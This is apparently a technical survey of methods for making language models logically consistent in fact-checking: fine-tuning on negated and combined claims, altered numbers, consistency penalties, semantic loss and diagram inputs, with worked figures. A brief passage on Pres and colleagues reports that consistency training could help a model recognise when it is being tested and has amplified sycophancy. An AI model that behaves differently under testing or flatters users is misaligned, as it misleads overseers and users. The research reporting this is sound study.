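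### Training on "not", "and" and "or"

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned larger models and did measure consistency. They reasoned that a model must be consistent if it answers a claim and all its variants correctly, so they tried to improve consistency by training for accuracy.

The training set contained 4,000 statements from the Freebase knowledge graph: 1,000 true facts, 1,000 false counterparts, 1,000 pairs joined by "and", and 1,000 pairs joined by "or". Before each statement, the model read a list of about 1,000 tokens of facts from the graph. A single claim counted as true if it was on the list. An "and" statement counted as true if both parts were on the list, and an "or" statement if at least one part was.

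They used QLoRA, which freezes a model's large tables of parameters and trains a correction to each. The correction is the product of two much smaller tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, for example, two tables of 4,096 by 16 contain 131,072 numbers to train instead of almost 17 million. QLoRA also stores the frozen parameters less precisely to save memory.

Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 0.69 to 0.88 and average consistency from 0.74 to 0.88 across three models and three knowledge graphs. Results differ widely between kinds of statement, as the next table shows. Its first three rows are calculated from the published results.

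| Statements | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts and false counterparts | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Joined by "and" | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Joined by "or" | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

For single facts, the gain in accuracy accounts for almost all of the gain in consistency. As calculated earlier, consistency before training was close to its lower limit, which is twice the accuracy minus one. It was just as close after training.

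| Model and graph | | Accuracy | Lower limit on consistency | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, Freebase | Before | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| | After | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Llama2-7B, NELL | Before | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| | After | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2B, Wikidata | Before | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| | After | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The other six combinations of model and graph follow the same pattern. After training, all nine are within 0.01 of the limit, a difference that rounding could explain. Consistency therefore rose by about two points for each one-point rise in accuracy.

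This is still a good result for users. The model almost never gets both members of a pair wrong, so nearly every remaining mistake shows up as a contradiction. The task probably makes such double errors rare, because a model would have to reject a fact that is on the list and also accept a false counterpart that isn't.

### Why consistency fell on "or"

For statements joined by "or", consistency fell in four of the six combinations of model and graph, but some of these falls came with better accuracy. Before training, Gemma-2B's accuracy on the NELL graph was 0.75 for "or" and 0.33 for "and". If each part is equally likely to be true or false, a model that accepts every combined statement will be right 75 per cent of the time on "or" and 25 per cent on "and". Gemma-2B was probably close to doing that, and a model that accepts everything never breaks the "or" rule. Training raised Gemma-2B's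 accuracy on "or" to 0.88 but lowered its consistency from 0.98 to 0.87.

That explanation doesn't apply to Llama2-7B on the same graph. Its accuracy on "or" fell from 0.75 to 0.73, and its consistency from 0.95 to 0.78.

The results may also come from different versions of a model. Ghosh and colleagues saved intermediate versions while training for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), then chose the best version separately for each graph and each kind of statement. After training, Llama2-13B had an accuracy of 0.76 and a consistency of 0.97 on Freebase's "or" statements. Its direct answers were therefore wrong 24 per cent of the time, but differed from those implied by its answers on the separate parts only 3 per cent of the time. So the implied answers were wrong at least 21 per cent of the time. That requires an error rate above 10 per cent on the parts, but the reported rate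 on single facts is 7 per cent. Either the two results come from different versions, or the parts of the "or" statements were harder than the single facts. Anyone deploying the model has to pick one version, which may not match the best published score on every kind of statement.

### Beyond the training set

All the training statements came from Freebase, but accuracy on single facts also rose on the NELL graph for all three models. On the Wikidata graph, it rose only for Gemma-2B, the weakest of the three there.

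After fine-tuning, average accuracy on longer formulas improved much more than average consistency. Ghosh and colleagues tested statements of the form "p or (q and r)" and "p and (q or r)", which were not in the training set. Over 12 combinations of model, graph and formula, average accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.73 and average consistency from 0.78 to 0.79. Consistency rose in six of the combinations and fell in the other six.

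For Llama2-13B on NELL, consistency on "p and (q or r)" rose from 0.75 to 0.85 while accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Greater accuracy therefore cannot explain why the model's answers to the whole formula became more consistent with its answers to the parts.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested statements that begin "There exists an entity x such that", which they paired with their true logical negations instead of with swapped objects. Training on "not", "and" and "or" raised Gemma-2B's consistency on these statements from 0 to 0.80, but its accuracy only from 0.50 to 0.57. Before training, the model had apparently given every statement and its negation the same answer. Afterwards it gave opposite answers for most pairs but had learned little about which answer was right, and by the earlier formula it was consistently wrong on about a third of the pairs.

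Including such statements in the training data worked much better for the larger models. Llama2-13B reached an accuracy of 0.94 and a consistency of 0.88, compared with 0.66 and 0.37 without those statements. Training on a few statements similar to "not (p or q)" also raised its accuracy on statements of that form from 0.25 to 0.99, while its consistency fell from 1.00 to 0.98. The consistency score alone would therefore not have shown the improvement.

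The experiment with FEVER claims gave a similar result. Ghosh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400 claims and their handwritten negations. Consistency rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. Accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.95, mainly because the share of pairs with both answers wrong fell from about a quarter to 3 per cent.

Part of that improvement could come from cues in the wording. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), models trained on SciFact claims without evidence still predicted the labels much better than chance, probably because the handwritten negations had recognisable features. A claim-only test would show how much of Gemma-2B's accuracy on FEVER depends on the evidence, but Ghosh and colleagues do not report one. They also have no control group trained on 4,000 single facts, so their experiment leaves the question about extra data open too.

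### Costs and alternatives

Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it worse at others. As Ghosh and colleagues trained for more epochs, scores fell steadily on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Scores on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, rose slightly, from 0.926 to 0.94 for Gemma-2B. Ghosh and colleagues recommend stopping after a few epochs.

The damage may depend on the training method. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found that models were more likely to repeat an answer under negation when they were more confident in it. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The paper's training method therefore requires a larger change in the model's preferences when the original answer is more confident. This reduced these errors and harmed general ability less than standard fine-tuning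 did.

Large models may not need the training. Ghosh and colleagues instructed Llama2-70B to answer "Yes" when a fact was in the context and "No" otherwise, which raised its accuracy on single facts from 0.77 to 0.99 and its consistency from 0.53 to 0.99. Both scores rose from 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-4o. The same instruction made Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B slightly worse. Much of what the smaller models learned from 4,000 examples may therefore have been the rule that only listed facts count as true, which a more capable model can follow when the prompt states it.

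### Training on altered numbers

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the kind of variant matters. Aarnes and Setty took real claims that contain numbers, with gold evidence, and altered the numbers in six ways. For example, "3.5%" can become "three point five percent", which keeps the value, or "thirty-five percent", which changes it. A true claim stays true in the first case and becomes false in the second. False claims keep their label either way, although a new number could happen to be right.

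They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with QLoRA. The table shows how often each version was right about claims that were originally true.

| Training | Original claim | Number rewritten, same value | Number altered, claim now false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 84.9% | 62.8% |
| Original claims only | 95.8% | 95.8% | 8.7% |
| Original and altered claims | 93.2% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

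Fine-tuning on the original claims alone improved the model's score on the original test but made it far worse at detecting wrong numbers. We would expect roughly these scores from a model that bases its verdict on the evidence article and ignores the number in the claim. The original training data doesn't penalise this, because each article appears with only one label. Adding altered claims breaks the link between article and label, because the same article then appears with both a true claim and a false one, but the model then also rejected slightly more true claims.

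Aarnes and Setty then left out one kind of alteration at a time. In the next table, "value changed" means that a true claim has become false, and "value kept" means that it is still true. Each figure shows how often the model was right about that kind of alteration.

| Kind of alteration | Value changed: no training | Value changed: trained without this kind | Value changed: trained on all kinds | Value kept: trained without this kind | Value kept: trained on all kinds |
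|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits written as words | 69.6% | 62.0% | 96.3% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| "About" added | 85.1% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 54.0% | 89.2% |
| Number replaced by a range | 82.4% | 95.3% | 95.8% | 65.8% | 93.2% |
| Random number | 87.0% | 94.0% | 99.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Sign reversed | 27.3% | 67.3% | 98.1% | n/a | n/a |
| Number hidden by # symbols | 8.9% | 13.4% | 100% | n/a | n/a |

The benefit of fine-tuning partly transfers to kinds of variant missing from the training data. A model trained without ranges still rejected 95 per cent of the wrong ones, but it also rejected about a third of the correct ones. A model trained without examples of "about" rejected almost half of the claims that had only gained that word. These models tended to reject altered numbers in general, and needed examples that kept the value to learn which alterations were harmless. The tendency was stronger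 after training on random numbers alone, because a random replacement always made the claim false. That model accepted only 18 per cent of correct ranges.

This suggests that a set of variants should include both changes that preserve the label and changes that reverse it. The amount of extra data can't by itself explain the results, because each of these mixtures had one altered claim for every original and the results still differed greatly depending on which alterations the mixture contained.

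Aarnes and Setty label claims with hidden numbers, such as "a rate of ####", as false, but evidence can't refute a claim that gives no number. By FEVER's rules, the label would be "not enough information", which the two-label test doesn't allow. A model can hardly be expected to infer this convention, and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the expected label for only about 17 per cent of these claims. This inflates the fine-tuned model's lead on altered claims, where it scored 97.7 per cent against 74.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. Without the hidden numbers, the scores are roughly 97 and 87 per cent, so the fine-tuned model still does clearly better despite being much smaller.

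The fine-tuned model seems to compare quantities rather than just spot unnatural edits. It beat the untrained version by 7 to 8 points when the new number was within 25 per cent of the old one, and by about 3 points when the difference was more than 100 per cent. If it relied on signs of editing, it should have gained at least as much on the larger, more conspicuous changes. The skill also carried over to Spanish claims without any Spanish training data. Each result comes from a single training run, but most of the differences are far too large for chance to explain.

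The skill did not carry over to changes in the evidence. Aarnes and Setty tested this on VitaminC, using pairs in which the claim stays the same and only a number in the evidence changes. The untrained model judged both members of a pair correctly 84.3 per cent of the time. After training on altered claims, this fell to 54.5 per cent. The trained model accepted, for instance, that "$24.9 million" supports the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough for the altered claims but not for "more than". This might also help explain why ProToCo, whose variants also change only the claim, gained so little on VitaminC.

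Training on VitaminC raised the share of fully correct pairs to 96.6 per cent, but the trained model did worse than the untrained one on altered claims. A model trained on both kinds of change did not have this problem. It judged 97.2 per cent of the pairs correctly and did slightly better on each test than the model trained only for that test.

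## Does penalising disagreement during training work better?

In most published tests, penalising disagreement during training reduces self-contradiction much more than it improves accuracy, and without correct labels the penalty can make a model useless. ProToCo and the Freebase experiments scored each answer separately, whereas other methods compare a model's answers to a claim and to a variant of it, and add a penalty when they conflict.

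### Scoring answers in groups

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for consistency directly. In one of their examples, a model agrees that the flavour enhancer MSG is "totally safe" when a user suggests that it is safe, but agrees that people should not eat too much of it when a user suggests that it is harmful. Comparing the two answers shows that the model's answer depends on the user's opinion, but each looks acceptable on its own, so a training method that scores answers one at a time may reward both.

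This argument assumes that the scoring is imperfect, because a scorer with the correct label for every question would catch any mistake without comparing answers. Pres and colleagues accept that ordinary training can produce consistent models if the data cover enough cases, but they think developers have nearly used up the easily available data.

Their general objective adds a consistency score to the usual one. Training adjusts the model to maximise

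usual training score + λ × average of φ.

Here φ is 0 when a group of answers is consistent and −1 when it is not, and λ controls how much consistency counts. If λ is 0.5 and a fifth of the groups are inconsistent, the second part is −0.1. Researchers define φ by choosing a relation between inputs and the relation that must then hold between the answers. For example, two claims with the same meaning must get the same label.

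Training methods that adjust a model gradually can't directly use a score that jumps from 0 to −1, because a small adjustment usually leaves the score unchanged. Researchers therefore either use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning or replace it with a smooth measure of how far apart the model's probabilities are. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Pres and colleagues also describe a strict version that allows no contradictions. It is hard to train, so in practice a program has to discard inconsistent answers after the model produces them.

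Training can easily enforce the wrong relation between a model's answers. For facts, Pres and colleagues propose penalising a model whenever it gives the same answer to two statements that contradict each other. "Hanoi is in China" and "Hanoi is in Japan" contradict each other, but both are false, so this rule would penalise a model for correctly rejecting both. The rule works for a claim and its exact negation, or when one of the two statements is known to be true.

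The objective also doesn't specify which of two conflicting answers should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that the rules they state about their own behaviour predict what they do. If a model complies with a request when its stated rule doesn't predict that it will, training can make it either refuse the request or relax the rule, and φ is high either way. In claim verification, training can likewise change a right answer to match a wrong one.

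One objection Pres and colleagues address is that defining φ and collecting related inputs may be as hard as specifying good answers. They reply that recognising a clash is easier than writing a consistent answer, and that a language model can do the checking. Their reply is convincing for paraphrases and negations, where the rules are short, as long as the variants really do paraphrase or negate the claim.

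Another objection is that a model may avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful. To prevent this, the researchers recommend keeping the usual training alongside the consistency score, or penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They leave open how often consistency training will make a model too rigid for tasks where the context should change the answer. They also concede that larger general-purpose models have often made hand-built structure obsolete, but reply that their method constrains a model's behaviour and leaves its architecture unchanged.

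The last objections concern safety. A strong demand for consistency might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it. Pres and colleagues want developers to test for this, but they expect consistent models to be easier to audit. The later version of their paper adds that consistency training has amplified sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, in models built to study it.

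### How agreement turns into collapse

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general formula for training without labels, which minimises the average distance between a model's outputs for two versions of an input. A model can reach the best possible score, a distance of zero, by giving every input the same output. Elazar and colleagues saw part of this problem when they trained BERT on the disagreement penalty alone.

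Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, on yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Before any training, it changed its answer to 14.6 per cent of the questions when they were reworded. They then fine-tuned it with a loss that measured only the disagreement between its answers to a question and its paraphrase. Within one pass through the training data, the model was answering "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy had dropped to chance.

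They prevented this by adding a term for accuracy. Let p be the model's yes/no probabilities for a question, q its probabilities for the paraphrase, and y the correct answer. The combined loss is

½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] + λ [−ln p(y) − ln q(y)].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. Taking it in both directions means neither wording serves as the standard for the other. Sadanandan and Behzadan set λ to 1. The next table shows the loss calculated for invented probabilities.

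| P("Yes") for question and paraphrase | Correct answer | Disagreement term | Accuracy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | Yes | 0.36 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | Yes | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | Yes | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | No | 0 | 9.21 | 9.21 |

The last two rows describe a model that has collapsed to answering "Yes" every time. Its disagreement term is zero for every question, so training can change its answers only through the accuracy term.

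After training on 500 pairs of questions with the combined loss, the model changed its answer on 7 of 158 test questions, down from 23. It answered 130 of the original questions correctly, compared with 133 before training, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect partly carried over to a Spanish collection of X-rays, where the share of answers that changed fell from 13.6 to 7.8 per cent.

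The trained model got 28 of the 158 questions wrong and changed its answer on only 7 when they were reworded, so it repeated at least 21 of its mistakes. If it was equally accurate on both wordings, the number of questions it got wrong both times rose from about 13 to about 24. Of the 16 disagreements that disappeared, roughly 5 became two right answers and 11 became two wrong ones. A hospital that used rewording to catch mistakes would therefore catch fewer after the training.

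The accuracy term covers the paraphrase as well as the original question, so it would push the two answers towards agreement even without the disagreement term. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that giving the accuracy term more weight reduced the gain in consistency, which suggests the disagreement term did contribute. To measure how much, they would need to train a model on the same 500 labelled pairs with the accuracy term alone.

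They had trained layers 15 to 19 because they had found an internal signal at layer 17 that reacted to phrasing and could change the answer. Training layers 0 to 10 instead stabilised the model's probabilities more. A signal can therefore help explain an inconsistency without showing the best place to correct it.

Consistency training can also leave a model undecided. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) trains a model to judge several candidate answers to a question, of which at most one can be right, so their probabilities should add up to one. With only that requirement, the probabilities tended to become equal, so the method needed an extra term to counteract this. Burns and colleagues had included the second term in their formula for a similar reason.

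Another safeguard is a target that stays fixed during training. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge whether a chatbot's reply breaks any of a set of rules, so a reply that breaks one rule also breaks the set. But Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a reply about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old when given only the rule on regulated advice, and found no violation when given all 57 rules. Across six models, the share of inconsistent verdicts rose from roughly 10–30 per cent with two rules to 40–80 per cent with 57.

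Telling the models to go through the rules one by one helped three of them and made two worse. Liao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-4-31B to give a verdict on the whole set that matched the one implied by its original judgements of the separate rules. This substantially reduced inconsistency. Those original judgements stay fixed, so a model can't match them by giving the same verdict to everything.

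The fixed target, the model's separate judgements on each rule, may be wrong. If a model wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies under each rule, and these mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag 68 per cent of harmless replies under at least one of 57 rules (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). Some of the inconsistency that Liao and colleagues measured may come from these false alarms, and training the overall verdict to match them would make it worse. Liao and colleagues point out that one could just as well train the separate judgements to match the overall verdict, and they want developers to make that choice explicitly.

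### Semantic loss

Paraphrases and negations involve two answers at a time, but many rules link several facts. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) train models called LoCo-LMs with the semantic loss, which works for any rule built from "not", "and", "or" and "if". The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the combinations of true and false that the rule allows.

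One of their rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.3 to "a daffodil is mortal".

| Flower | Mortal | Does the rule allow it? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| True | False | No | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| False | True | Yes | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| False | False | Yes | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |

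The allowed rows add up to 0.37, so the loss is −ln 0.37 = 0.99. Training can reduce the loss by making the model more confident that a daffodil is mortal, which is what we want, or less confident that it is a flower. The rule by itself would therefore also push the model towards the false belief that a daffodil is not a flower.

Calanzone and colleagues avoid this by adding the known fact that a daffodil is a flower. That leaves only the first row, so the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Ordinary training with both facts labelled "true" gives the same loss, −ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 = 1.31. When the first fact is known to be true, the semantic loss therefore has the same effect as ProToCo, which uses logic to derive a label and then trains on it.

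For a claim and its negation, the allowed combinations are true–false and false–true. If a model gives each statement a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, even though the probabilities add up to one. Only two confident, opposite answers bring the loss to zero. This discourages indecision, but a model that is confidently wrong about both statements scores as well as one that is confidently right about both.

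The number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Calanzone and colleagues use a program that turns each rule into a compact circuit for calculating the sum. This took about 2.5 milliseconds per rule in their tests. The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities for different facts are independent.

They tested the method on BeliefBank's facts about animals and plants with Macaw, the model that Mitchell and colleagues had combined with the ConCoRD solver. Here the solver's answers had an F1 score of 0.91 and satisfied 91 per cent of the applicable rules, about the same as before. The table shows the results of training with an ordinary loss and with the semantic loss.

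| Training facts | F1, ordinary loss | F1, semantic loss | Rules obeyed, ordinary loss | Rules obeyed, semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from which the rules start | 0.03 | 0.96 | 72% | 99% |
| Random 5% of all training facts | 0.72 | 0.81 | 82% | 92% |
| Random 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 90% | 93% |
| Random 75% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 98% | 98% |

With the facts in the first row, the semantic loss beat the solver on both measures, and the trained model also took about a third less time to answer the test questions. The ordinary loss did very badly there because most of the facts were false, and the model began rejecting almost everything, as described earlier. But the semantic loss also used the rules, so a fairer comparison would use them to label more facts and then train on those with the ordinary loss.

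The advantage shrinks quickly with more labelled facts. With 10 per cent of the training set, about 107 of its 1,072 facts, the ordinary loss already gave a slightly higher F1 score, although the semantic loss still produced a more consistent model.

Calanzone and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. The next table gives its F1 score on facts, the share of statement–negation pairs to which it gave opposite answers, and the share of "if … then" rules that its own answers obeyed. The table's average also includes three other measures of consistency.

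| Training of Llama-2-7B | F1 on facts | Negation | "If … then" | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Semantic loss, negation only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Semantic loss, "if … then" only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Semantic loss, both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Training on "if … then" rules alone gave the model a near-perfect score on those rules, but the model then gave the same answer to a statement and its negation in 99 per cent of pairs. Training on negation alone made it break more "if … then" rules. A single consistency score would have hidden these trade-offs. Only the model trained on both did well on both, and it averaged 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the 70-billion-parameter version without this training.

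The model trained with the ordinary loss is a weak comparison here too. Its training data included the facts used for testing, yet it scored lower on them than the untrained model. It also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, so its training probably failed for reasons unrelated to logic.

The gains from the semantic loss partly carried over to other data. On ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on six broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", and tested it on more specific members of them. Its average score rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but its consistency on reversed rules, which go from "not B" to "not A", fell from 0.84 to 0.59. They warn that training on incorrect rules can make a model less consistent. People have to supply correct rules in advance, which is easier for paraphrases and negations than for rules such as "if it is a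 bird, it can fly".

### The same diagram for equivalent problems

Liu, Dong and colleagues propose a method called LoGIST in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*. It gives the model an extra input that stays the same when the logic of a problem does, and adds no penalty for conflicting answers.

In the test described earlier, models changed more than a fifth of their answers when problems were rewritten in logically equivalent forms. The rewrites turned "if p then q" into "not p or q", added double negations, or replaced "not (p and q)" with "not p or not q". To check whether the rewritten problems were simply harder for the models, Liu and colleagues compared two rewritten versions of each problem. Qwen3-Next-80B still gave different answers to 19.2 per cent of the problems, against 2.6 per cent when it saw the same version twice. For GPT-o3, 12.5 per cent of answers changed from right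 to wrong and 10.8 per cent from wrong to right.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise equivalent logic. They show that neither version is much harder than the other. Difficulty may still matter, because if both versions are hard for a model, it may rely on the wording of each and change its answer in either direction.

LoGIST represents each problem as a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart of yes/no questions. For the rule "If Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the soccer club", the first question is whether Carlos is good at soccer. If he is not, the rule holds. If he is, the next question is whether he joins the club, and the rule holds only if he does. "Carlos is not good at soccer, or he joins the club" produces the same diagram. All equivalent formulas about the same facts do, as long as the questions come in a fixed order and the program merges identical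 branches.

LoGIST uses the diagrams in four steps.

1. A program turns the logical form of the problem into a diagram. It chooses the order of the questions by working backwards from the statement that the model has to judge.
2. A small network, the encoder, converts the diagram into a list of numbers. Its training pulls diagrams with the same structure together and pushes different ones apart, which researchers call contrastive training.
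3. A second network converts this list into a form that resembles the language model's own hidden states.
4. Some layers of the language model receive the result as an extra input. An adjustable gate, which is almost closed at first, controls how much influence it has.

Training used only problems with "if … then" rules, so all the rewritten forms were new to the models. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's averages over four sets of rewritten problems, calculated from the published results. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written-out reasoning. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods that reward only a correct final answer.

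| Training method | Changed answers, without LoGIST | Changed answers, with LoGIST | Accuracy, without LoGIST | Accuracy, with LoGIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.3% | 15.8% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| PPO | 31.0% | 15.3% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| GRPO | 35.6% | 19.8% | 61.2% | 65.8% |

Without LoGIST, the three methods were almost equally accurate, but the models trained by reinforcement learning changed their answers far more often. LoGIST roughly halved those models' changes but raised their accuracy by only about four points. After PPO with LoGIST, the model gave the same answer to 86.1 per cent of problems before and after a mixture of rewrites, but its accuracy on the rewritten problems was only 64.2 per cent. It must therefore have repeated a wrong answer on at least 21.9 per cent of the problems.

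LoGIST also helped on existing tests. On FOLIO, Llama's accuracy rose by 3.9 points with PPO and 2.9 points with GRPO. The method increases the number of parameters by about 3 per cent and slows the model by about 2 per cent.

The benefit depends on how the model receives the diagram. When Liu and colleagues described the diagram in words in the prompt after supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed rewrites barely changed and the share of changed answers rose from 19.0 to 21.3 per cent. The encoder's contrastive training also mattered. For a smaller Qwen model trained with GRPO, accuracy on the mixed rewrites was 59.0 per cent without LoGIST, 59.5 per cent with an encoder that lacked contrastive training, and 62.0 per cent with the full method.

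Given a correct diagram, standard software can work out whether the premises prove the statement, so it would answer correctly every time. LoGIST's practical value therefore depends on how it performs when the logical form is unreliable. To test this, Liu and colleagues had the original Llama model translate the problems into logic. Of its translations of the mixed rewrites, 73.6 per cent had the correct structure, but only 15.3 per cent matched the correct formulas exactly, mostly because the names differed. With these translations, accuracy after GRPO fell only from 66.8 to 65.6 per cent, still above the 62.7 per cent without LoGIST. A solver using the same translations would reach about 74 per cent if it answered correctly whenever the structure was right. Liu and colleagues wanted to improve the model's own reasoning, but a user who only needs correct answers might do better with the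 solver.

Yadla's *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training* penalises differences inside the model more directly. It uses five rewriting rules to pair problems from FOLIO and ProofWriter, another set of logic problems, with versions that have the same meaning. The model is trained on the correct answers as usual, with an added penalty that grows as its internal representations of the two versions move apart. For Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, the contradiction rate was 19 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. If these were yes/no questions, the earlier formula would imply that the share of pairs with both answers wrong rose by about 10 points.

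### Negation without stock answers

Negation requires the model's answer to change, so a training method has to specify how it should change. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, models that had answered an open question correctly gave the same answer to the negated question in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. The paper's confidence-based training method, ALiT, strengthens a change that the model already makes when the input contains "not".

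Suppose a model asked for the capital of Spain gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" a score of 6. Adding "not" to the question changes the scores to 8 and 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". Doubling that change would give 6 and 8, putting "Paris" ahead by 2. ALiT chooses the smallest multiple of the change that puts another answer ahead by at least a fixed fraction of the original lead. If that fraction is a half, the required lead here is 2, so doubling is enough. Training then teaches the model to reproduce the new scores and penalises it for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

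The next table compares ALiT with other ways of training Gemma 3-12B. Unlikelihood training makes an unwanted answer less probable, and DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The results come from five sets of questions that were not in the training data. Diversity is low when a model gives the same answer to many questions of the same kind.

| Training | Answer changes under "not" | New answer is of the right kind | Diversity of answers | General ability |
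|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

DPO changed the model's answer most often, but almost half of the new answers were of the wrong kind, such as something other than a city when the question asked for one. Supervised fine-tuning produced a milder form of collapse, in which the model relied on a few stock answers. A stock answer is wrong when the question rules it out, as "What is not the capital of France?" rules out "Paris". In such cases, supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2 to 18.8 per cent, while ALiT raised it to 40.2 per cent. Even after ALiT, the model repeated the ruled-out answer in most of these cases.

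Claim verification is stricter, because the negation of a supported claim has only one correct label, whereas any city other than Madrid correctly answers the question about Spain. ALiT shows that training can make a model respond more strongly to "not", but it does not test whether the model then judges negated claims correctly.

### Where the penalty did not help

Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, tried a consistency penalty on a task where it should have been especially useful. A personal assistant can save money by storing its plan for a request and reusing it when the user rephrases the request. A classifier that always gives equivalent requests the same label is useful for this even if the label is wrong. Basu trained a small classifier on eight examples of each kind of request, with and without the penalty, and repeated the training with five random starting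 points.

With the penalty, accuracy on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants, fell from 91.6 to 90.9 per cent and consistency from 89.4 to 89.0 per cent. Training took more than three times as long. On Basu's own, more varied collection, accuracy hardly changed, at about 22 per cent, but consistency fell from 66.5 to 58.8 per cent. This result is harder to interpret because the same kind of classifier had reached 55.3 per cent accuracy on that collection in the main experiment.

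The classifier's ordinary training may explain why penalising disagreement didn't improve results on MASSIVE. That training was already contrastive, so it moved the representations of requests with the same label closer together and those of other requests further apart. An extra penalty for disagreement may therefore have added little. The same could be true of a claim-verification model trained on many correctly labelled paraphrases.

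A penalty that helps one version of a model can harm another. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) tested a disagreement penalty on a model that finds personal information in text. The model processed each training text twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the penalty grew with the difference between the two results. In an early version of the model, the penalty raised the F1 score by 0.6 points on texts in seven languages. In a later version tested on twenty languages, the same penalty at the same weight lowered the score by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of 0.3 points.

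## What happens when the model labels its own variants?

A model that trains on its own labels usually becomes more consistent, but there is little reason to expect it to become more accurate unless the procedure also corrects some of its mistakes. Logical rules alone don't correct them, because applying the rules to a wrong label just copies the error to every variant of the claim.

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to 100 claims and gets 70 right. A program then uses those answers to label three paraphrases or negations of each claim, producing 210 correct labels and 90 wrong ones. If training works perfectly, the model's answers to all 400 questions will match one another logically, so it will be 100 per cent consistent and 70 per cent accurate. Its errors will also be harder to find, because the 30 claims it got wrong will no longer produce contradictions.

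A model's own labelling mistakes usually follow a pattern. For example, it may accept any claim that shares enough words with the evidence, and training on its labels can reinforce that habit as easily as good judgement. Random mistakes would do less harm, because the model could still learn the right pattern from the 70 per cent of labels that are correct.

### When a vote corrects mistakes

One remedy is to ask about each claim in several wordings and use the most common answer as the label. If five yes/no answers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three answers are right. The probability of that is

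10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

| Accuracy of each answer | How mistakes fall across wordings | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Independently | 84% | 95% |
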